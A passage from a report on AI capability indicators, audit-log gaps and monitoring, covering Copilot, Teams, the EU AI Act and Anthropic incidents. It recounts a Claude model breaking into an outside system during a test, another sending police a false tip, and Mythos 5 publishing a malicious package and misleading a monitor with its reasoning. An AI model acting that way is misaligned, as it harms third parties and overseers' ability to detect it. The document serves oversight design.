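This seems to favour hardware over software, but Apple's recent MacBook Neo makes the comparison less clear. The laptop has no separate camera light and draws one on the screen instead. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) first presumed that this was less secure, then withdrew the claim. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* states that untrusted software can't use the camera without showing the light, even if it has taken control of the core of the operating system. In a message reproduced in Willison (2026), the developer Guilherme Rambo explains that an isolated part of the chip draws the light, which he calls "almost as secure" as a hardware one.

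That rests on the maker's design claim and one developer's opinion, not an independent test. If it holds, an indicator should be judged mainly by whether the thing it reports on can change it. An AI agent shouldn't be able to write to the panel that shows its own permissions, and the panel's entries shouldn't come from the model's descriptions of itself.

Mute buttons show how much the user's command, the indicator and the measured microphone activity can differ on one device. For *Are You Really Muted?* (2022), Yang, West and colleagues surveyed 223 users of video conferencing apps. About half (111) thought the app had no access to the microphone while they were muted, and 173 said it should have access only when they were unmuted.

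The researchers then traced what ten conferencing apps did with microphone data on several operating systems. They found three kinds of behaviour:

- Browser versions used the browser's own mute function, which cut off the sound. The browser's microphone indicator went out.
- Most apps installed on Windows or macOS kept their access but didn't read the sound continuously. They checked status signals, apparently to tell whether a muted person was talking. The system's indicator stayed on.
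- Webex, installed on Windows or macOS, read the sound continuously while muted. The system's indicator stayed on here too.

The system indicator correctly showed that the apps had access to the microphone, but it looked the same whether or not an app was reading the sound. The crossed-out microphone in the app's own window showed only that the user had pressed the button. People who relied on it were right that other participants couldn't hear them, but wrong to take it as a sign that the app had stopped reading the sound.

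While muted, the version of Webex tested on Windows sent its servers statistics about sound volume once a minute. The researchers' program could use such statistics to tell six background activities apart with about 82 per cent accuracy. The browser's mute was more trustworthy because the browser enforced it and the app could not override it. The apps may have changed since 2022, so this design lesson is more durable than the finding about Webex.

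Yang and colleagues couldn't trace Microsoft's Teams and Skype because the apps communicated with Windows in an undocumented way. They reported that they could not determine what the two apps did. A panel should likewise show "unknown" when there is no way to determine whether a capability is off.

### Two displays from Microsoft

Since July 2026, Copilot has shown one standard message when a data loss prevention policy blocks it from using some content. Microsoft (2026) explains that users previously got different messages in different situations and could mistake a block for a fault in the service. The message can appear for labelled files and emails, prompts that contain sensitive information, and web searches that a policy forbids. It appears in Copilot products that run on Microsoft's chat software, including those in Teams, Edge and the web version of Outlook.

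This message is better than a toggle because it appears when the policy actually restricts something. An administrator can test the policy by asking Copilot about a harmless document with a forbidden label. If the message appears, the policy worked for that document in that app at that moment.

The absence of the message is much harder to interpret. The question may have involved no restricted content, or a fault may have caused Copilot to skip the policy. During the January 2026 fault, Copilot summarised labelled emails because it didn't exclude them, so a message triggered by exclusion would not have appeared. Microsoft also says the underlying protections haven't changed, so the new message makes blocks easier to see but not more reliable.

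Sources disagree about when Microsoft began rolling out its switch for AI in Teams meetings. In July, *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap* (Endicott, 2026) described it as a current feature, and SC Media's *Microsoft Teams allows users to turn off AI features* reported that the rollout had begun early that month. But a Microsoft (2026) notice updated on 26 August gave mid-September as the start. These are planned dates, so they don't confirm that every customer has received the switch.

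During a meeting, a licensed organiser or presenter can use the switch to turn off Copilot and Facilitator, an AI assistant for meetings. All participants see an indicator of whether meeting AI is active. This helps people who can't operate the switch, although it is unclear from the notice whether the indicator reflects the switch's setting or the actual processing.

Microsoft changed the stated scope of the switch before releasing it. In May, Microsoft wrote that the switch would cover Copilot, Facilitator and the meeting recap. The August version of the notice drops the recap from that list and adds that recording and transcription will also go off, similar to an earlier control described in Microsoft's *Copilot in Teams meetings* (2025). But the same notice still lists recording and transcription among the things whose behaviour won't change, so an administrator would have to try the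 switch to find out which statement is right.

Switching meeting AI off also has limits that the label doesn't show. Notes the AI has already produced remain available, and the AI comes back on automatically if someone starts transcription. A colleague could therefore restart it during a sensitive discussion for which the organiser had turned it off. The indicator should then change, but people who miss a camera light may miss this too.

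A missing switch is ambiguous too. Teams hides the switch when company policy has disabled meeting AI, but people without a licence can't use it even when the AI is available. Participants also can't rely on the absence of a transcript to tell them that the AI is off. Another Microsoft notice (2026) describes AI recaps, planned for October, that work without a saved transcript or recording.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

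Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. They must also be able to override the system or stop it with a "stop" button or something similar.

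The article doesn't mention measured states, check times or an "unknown" display, and a provider could reasonably argue for different designs. Still, it is hard to see how someone could understand a system's abilities from a panel that wrongly shows one as off, or rely on a stop button that confirms only that it was clicked.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most office assistants fall outside the high-risk category. So would the test environment in the worked example, because the Act generally exempts testing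 before a system reaches the market.

### Clutter and false confidence

Adding indicators can make a panel worse. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that too many signals can hide the important ones, and that people may fail to notice or understand a signal that is on the screen. Their guidance is a synthesis of earlier research and expert opinion, based on 120 articles and comments from two groups of practitioners, the first with eight people and the second with thirteen. Designers therefore can't use it to determine how many rows are too many.

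Some of the clutter is avoidable. Suppose each row is checked every 15 minutes and one check in a hundred doesn't finish, for unrelated reasons each time. A row that changed to "unknown" after each unfinished check would do so about once a day, and a panel with 40 such rows would do it about 38 times a day. Waiting for two consecutive unfinished checks cuts this to about once every two and a half days for the whole panel, but leaves an outdated result up for another 15 minutes. Confirmed rows can also shrink to a single line, leaving space for the ones that need attention.

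False confidence is the more serious worry. Portnoff and colleagues cite research on the lock symbol browsers displayed for encrypted connections. People often thought it meant the website itself was safe, and they didn't behave differently when it was missing. Administrators could similarly misread "off, confirmed" to mean that every route is off. The row should therefore name the routes it covers and show "unknown" instead of just leaving out the confirmation.

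People may also pay less attention once they trust a protection. In the camera experiments, 5 of the 24 people whose own webcam had once come on unexpectedly noticed the indicator during the computer task, compared with 81 of the 143 who had never had this happen. Portnoff and colleagues suggest that the first group had grown used to protecting themselves, such as by covering the lens at home. The group is small and other explanations are possible, but the result fits the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found with steady automation. This is a good reason for the test software to stop automatically when a check finds a connection, instead of depending on somebody to read the panel.

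The objection is strong against badges that only repeat a setting, because they make operators more confident without giving them any new evidence. It is weaker against a row that shows a measured result, which will sometimes contradict what the operator believes.

Of the five display rules, only the one about announcing changes has direct experimental support, and that comes from research on laptop cameras. The accidents and the microphone study show that a system's actual state can differ from what was commanded, but they don't show that adding a second line with the measured state to a panel would correct people's beliefs. Surveys show that people misunderstand what settings cover, but they don't test whether a clearer description helps. The rules about check times and "unknown" rest on analogy with industrial safety. No published experiment seems to test whether marks beside written rules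 change what developers do.

Researchers could give administrators either the old row or the redesigned one, leave a connection open on one of the machines, and count how many start the test anyway. Such an experiment needn't be large, since Portnoff and colleagues needed only 81 people to detect the difference between 41 and 93 per cent.

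## Logs that show a disabled capability in use

A log records what people and agents did with the system between checks, whereas a control panel shows only what the last check found on the routes it covered. If the panel lists web access as off but the log shows that the assistant fetched a web page, the operator learns of the mistake without having suspected it.

### What to record

An entry such as "web page fetched, 14:17" doesn't by itself show that a disabled capability was used, because web access may have been on at 14:17. The log must therefore also record every change to the setting, with the old and new values, the time, the scope, and who or what made the change (an administrator, the vendor or an automatic process).

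Organisations use Microsoft's audit log to look up who did what in its office software, but according to a notice from Microsoft (2025), the log began recording administrators' changes to Copilot agents only between late October and mid-November 2025. An administrator who wanted to know in August 2025 who had set agents to "No users", and when, would presumably not have found the answer there. In another notice, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that the log listed the wrong author for a data loss prevention policy that the company had deployed itself, showing a Microsoft email address instead of "Microsoft Corporation". Microsoft rated the impact as low, but an administrator who finds an unfamiliar address beside a new policy has to work out whether an intruder added it.

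The log should also record every attempted use of the capability, with the user, the route and the outcome. This includes blocked attempts, which are evidence that the block works. An attempt that failed because the web page was down is not evidence of that, so its outcome should be recorded as something other than "blocked".

Each log entry should record the version of the system, including the model, the software around it and the available tools. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether an update made the disabled capability accessible.

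### The alarm rule

At the law firm, where the switch for web access disabled only the search tool, one day's log might look like this.

| Time | Recorded by | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Settings page | Administrator changes web access from on to off, for all staff in every app | Saved |
| 09:20 | Search tool | Web request for an analyst, version 5.2 | Blocked |
| 12:30 | Update service | Vendor replaces version 5.2 with 5.3 | Installed |
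| 14:17 | Firewall | Web request from a program the assistant is running for the same analyst, version 5.3 | Succeeded |

*An invented log.*

One rule catches the last entry:

> Raise an alarm when an action succeeds if the last setting that applied to its capability, user and app was "off".

The update at 12:30 looks like the cause, but nobody had used the program tool earlier that morning, so the log doesn't show whether the route was already open.

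The rule works only if the software counts a web request from the program tool as web access. An alarm that monitored only the search tool would register one blocked request and no successful ones, which would seem to confirm the administrator's mistaken belief. It is safer to record requests at a point that all known routes pass through, such as the firewall.

Some settings take time to apply. Microsoft warned that disabled Copilot agents could take up to 24 hours to disappear, so an alarm one minute after disabling one would often be premature. The software can mark use of the capability during the delay as "setting not yet in force" and raise the alarm if use continues past the stated time.

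The rule should also use the scope the operator intended rather than the vendor's current definition. When Microsoft stopped treating Researcher and Analyst as ordinary agents, a rule based on Microsoft's list of agents would have stopped covering them, but one based on the administrator's own list would have raised an alarm the first time an employee opened either.

### Gaps in Copilot's records

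An alarm that relies on a log can't detect an action the log leaves out. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file and reported its contents without the expected entry in the audit log. As he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he came across the problem while trying to produce log entries to test one of his company's products. The gap could therefore arise by chance, but someone could also cause it deliberately.

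Korman reported it to Microsoft that day. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish a day later. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to disclose the problem. It had rated the flaw "important", a step below "critical", and did not issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw. It first explained this by saying that customers didn't need to take any action. Korman's account is the only known source for these replies, and no public statement by Microsoft has been found.

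The gap had apparently existed for at least a year. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of another company, drew attention to it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Customers didn't have to install anything, as Microsoft said, but they needed to know about the missing entries because the fix couldn't restore them. A company that investigated a suspected leak in spring 2025 might have closed the case because the log showed no sign that anyone had opened the file. It would have had reason to reopen the case, but Microsoft didn't notify it. Korman raises the same concern about organisations that rely on the log to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Nobody has published how many file accesses went unrecorded.

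*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes an independent test after the fix, in which the log listed the files Copilot had read. This is good evidence that the log was accurate for the kind of request tested, on the day of the test.

A second gap affected the record of settings. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports on tests that the monitoring company Datadog ran on Microsoft's tool for building agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the audit log did not record when someone changed an agent's sign-in requirements, changed the logging of its activity, shared the agent, or published a new version. Someone could therefore have switched off an agent's conversation log without leaving a record. An administrator who later saw no conversations might have concluded that nobody was using the agent.

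### Scheduled test events

An empty log may mean that nobody used the capability, that someone used it by a route that isn't logged, or that the logging has stopped working. Korman and Knowles both found their gaps in logging by performing a known action and looking for the entry it should have produced. Knowles created an agent, made several changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours in case the entries were late, and then searched for them.

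One such test isn't enough. All four reported events appeared in the log when Datadog retested them in October 2025, but two had failed again by 13 November. In March 2026 Knowles still saw them only occasionally or not at all, while Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

The law firm can run the same kind of test on a schedule. Every hour, a small program sends a harmless web request by each known route to a page the firm owns. Each request carries a new number. Within five minutes, the log should contain an entry with that number and the outcome "blocked". If the entry is missing, the control panel should show logging as unconfirmed, and nobody should draw conclusions from the absence of entries since the last successful test.

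The alarm depends on the log recording successful requests, and a correctly recorded block doesn't prove that the log would also record a success. The program therefore sends the same request from a test account with web access, as a positive control. Once a week, an engineer can mark that account as "off" in the settings while leaving its connection open, then check that the alarm triggers. The page keeps its own list of the numbers it receives, so the firm can compare that list with the log.

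Hourly tests can catch a fault that loses only some entries. If logging randomly drops one entry in ten, all 24 entries from a day of tests would still appear about 8 per cent of the time, and all 48 from two days less than 1 per cent of the time. But faults aren't always random. The Copilot gap affected some requests and not others, so a program that sent the same request every hour might never have triggered it. The test requests should vary, and some should copy how staff use the assistant.

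Log entries should go to a collector, a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the AI system change or delete old ones. The AI system shouldn't control the test program either. A collector is sensible even if nobody expects an AI agent to hide anything, because an agent with administrator permissions could delete logs while clearing a full disk. But the collector holds only the entries sent to it, so it won't show use of the capability through a route that nothing records.

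### The incident that Anthropic's first review missed

Even good records don't help if reviewers overlook the relevant ones. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system during a hacking test that was supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's review in July found three similar later incidents but missed this one.

According to Anthropic, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It determined that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, then tried seven more times, but the abort command didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It also looked for other ways to finish the task and found an outside machine that it took to be part of the exercise. There it used a password from a file to gain administrator access, collected more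 credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. An alarm for repeated failed attempts to abort might have led someone to check the run even if nobody was watching the network.

The July review looked for evidence that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, but only in runs where Anthropic believed that access had been possible. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, explains that the company relied on an "agentic search", apparently meaning that AI agents looked for the relevant records, because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the transcript of the January incident. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but it seems never to have examined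 these transcripts. If so, the review repeated the original mistake, because people were again wrong about which machines had a connection.

Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while it was assembling records for METR's independent investigation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

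Finding all four is reassuring, but that result is also compatible with a detection rate as low as 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. The first pass could have missed a run that used the internet without leaving a recognisable sign in its transcript. A separate network log would help to catch such a run.

### Live monitoring and later review

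Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Sampling takes little work but easily misses rare events. The four incidents consisted of seven runs. If, for example, 5 per cent of transcripts were sampled at random, the chance of including at least one of the seven would be about 30 per cent, and the chance of including the single January run would be 5 per cent.

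Reviewing logs after the fact also leaves time for harm. Anthropic discovered the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July about three months after it happened, and the January incident after about seven months. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply to earlier questions suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the cases disclosed in July.

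Another case was discovered after a similar delay. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further actions by Claude on real websites, which the company considered much less severe. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later. The police had flagged the tip as spam, but they called the delay unacceptable. The model's instructions hadn't prohibited submitting forms, so it had not used a disabled capability.

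Live monitoring can stop an action before it does any harm. Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's new tools are slower. Fortune (2026) reports that they are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Half an hour may be too long. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, 15 systems ran it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later.

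Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the three July incidents. The live monitor in the table below is the one Claude Code uses to block dangerous actions. The later monitor reads records after the event.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live: share of actions it would have blocked | 55% | 66% | 7% |
| Later: share of actions it flagged | about 50% during the attack | about 1% | Share not given, but it flagged the incident |

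*Results reported by Anthropic.*

The live monitor mostly failed on the research model, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which its instructions allowed. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the later monitor, which caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. Using both monitors would have exposed all three incidents. Anthropic says its new escape classifier also catches all three reliably, but it built the classifier after finding them, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would catch a new kind of failure.

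A live monitor holds up work while it checks each action, and each false alarm interrupts somebody. The classifiers for Claude Fable 5 flagged more than 40 per cent of the model's turns in each incident, many of them before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic leaves the classifiers out of hacking tests partly for this reason. Reviewing logs later interrupts nobody and lets people ask questions that nobody thought of at the time, but it can't undo a break-in.

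The alarm rule avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on whether an action is harmful, and a model's reasoning that the internet is simulated has no effect on a firewall. But the rule would miss a harmful action on a connection that was supposed to be open.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring after the system is on the market. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, and also requires them to monitor its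 operation according to the provider's instructions.

None of these duties applies yet. Like Article 14, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The three articles would probably not have applied to the cases described here, even if they had been in force, because they generally cover neither office assistants nor tests before release. In a high-risk use, a log that omitted relevant file accesses might breach Article 12, but none of the articles expressly requires anyone to perform a known action and check that the log records it.

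Anthropic already had the transcripts of its incidents, but nobody had examined the right ones. It found the January incident more than six months after it happened, which is longer than the minimum retention period. A company that deleted its logs as soon as that period ended could have lost the evidence.

### Private data and ignored alarms

A full log of an AI assistant contains what people typed, the files it read and what it replied, which can include medical details, legal advice and passwords. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a record of the files Copilot consulted could lead the other side in a lawsuit to demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly during a search.

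The usual way to protect privacy in logs is to record that something happened without recording its content. The alarm rule needs only the time, user, capability, route, version and outcome, so the firm can leave out the analyst's question and the text of the web page. But an investigator may need the content to find out whether client data left the firm. Even a file name can reveal private information, such as a patient's name. The firm could store the content separately and let investigators open it only after an alarm, but it would still hold the private data.

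Firms can also replace names with codes. This protects staff from casual curiosity, but anyone with the key can reverse it, and a detailed record of one person's day may identify them anyway. Deleting logs early limits what a thief can steal, but it removes evidence of problems discovered late. A firm can keep the short entries for years and delete the content after a few weeks, though anyone investigating an old alarm will then have less evidence.

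Too many false alarms can cause staff to miss real ones. If agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff receive 1,000 false alarms a day. They will start to dismiss alarms quickly, including some real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on the 97 emails about Power Peg.

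Operators can raise the alarm threshold, but then they miss weaker signs. Grouping repeated alarms into one saves time, but operators can overlook a new fault that is grouped with familiar ones. A second AI model can sort the alarms first, but the monitored model may mislead it by writing a convincing explanation of its own actions, as Mythos 5 misled Anthropic's monitor. Automatic pauses work even when everyone ignores the alarm, but if most pauses are needless, someone will be tempted to switch them off.

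The rule for disabled capabilities should produce fewer false alarms than a monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour, because a successful use while the setting reads "off" nearly always means that the block, the operator's understanding of its scope, or the log itself needs correcting. Scheduled test events need their own label so that they don't cause false alarms. The collector should apply this label, since it can match each event's number against the test program's list. If the AI system could apply the label, it could also exempt its own actions from the alarm.
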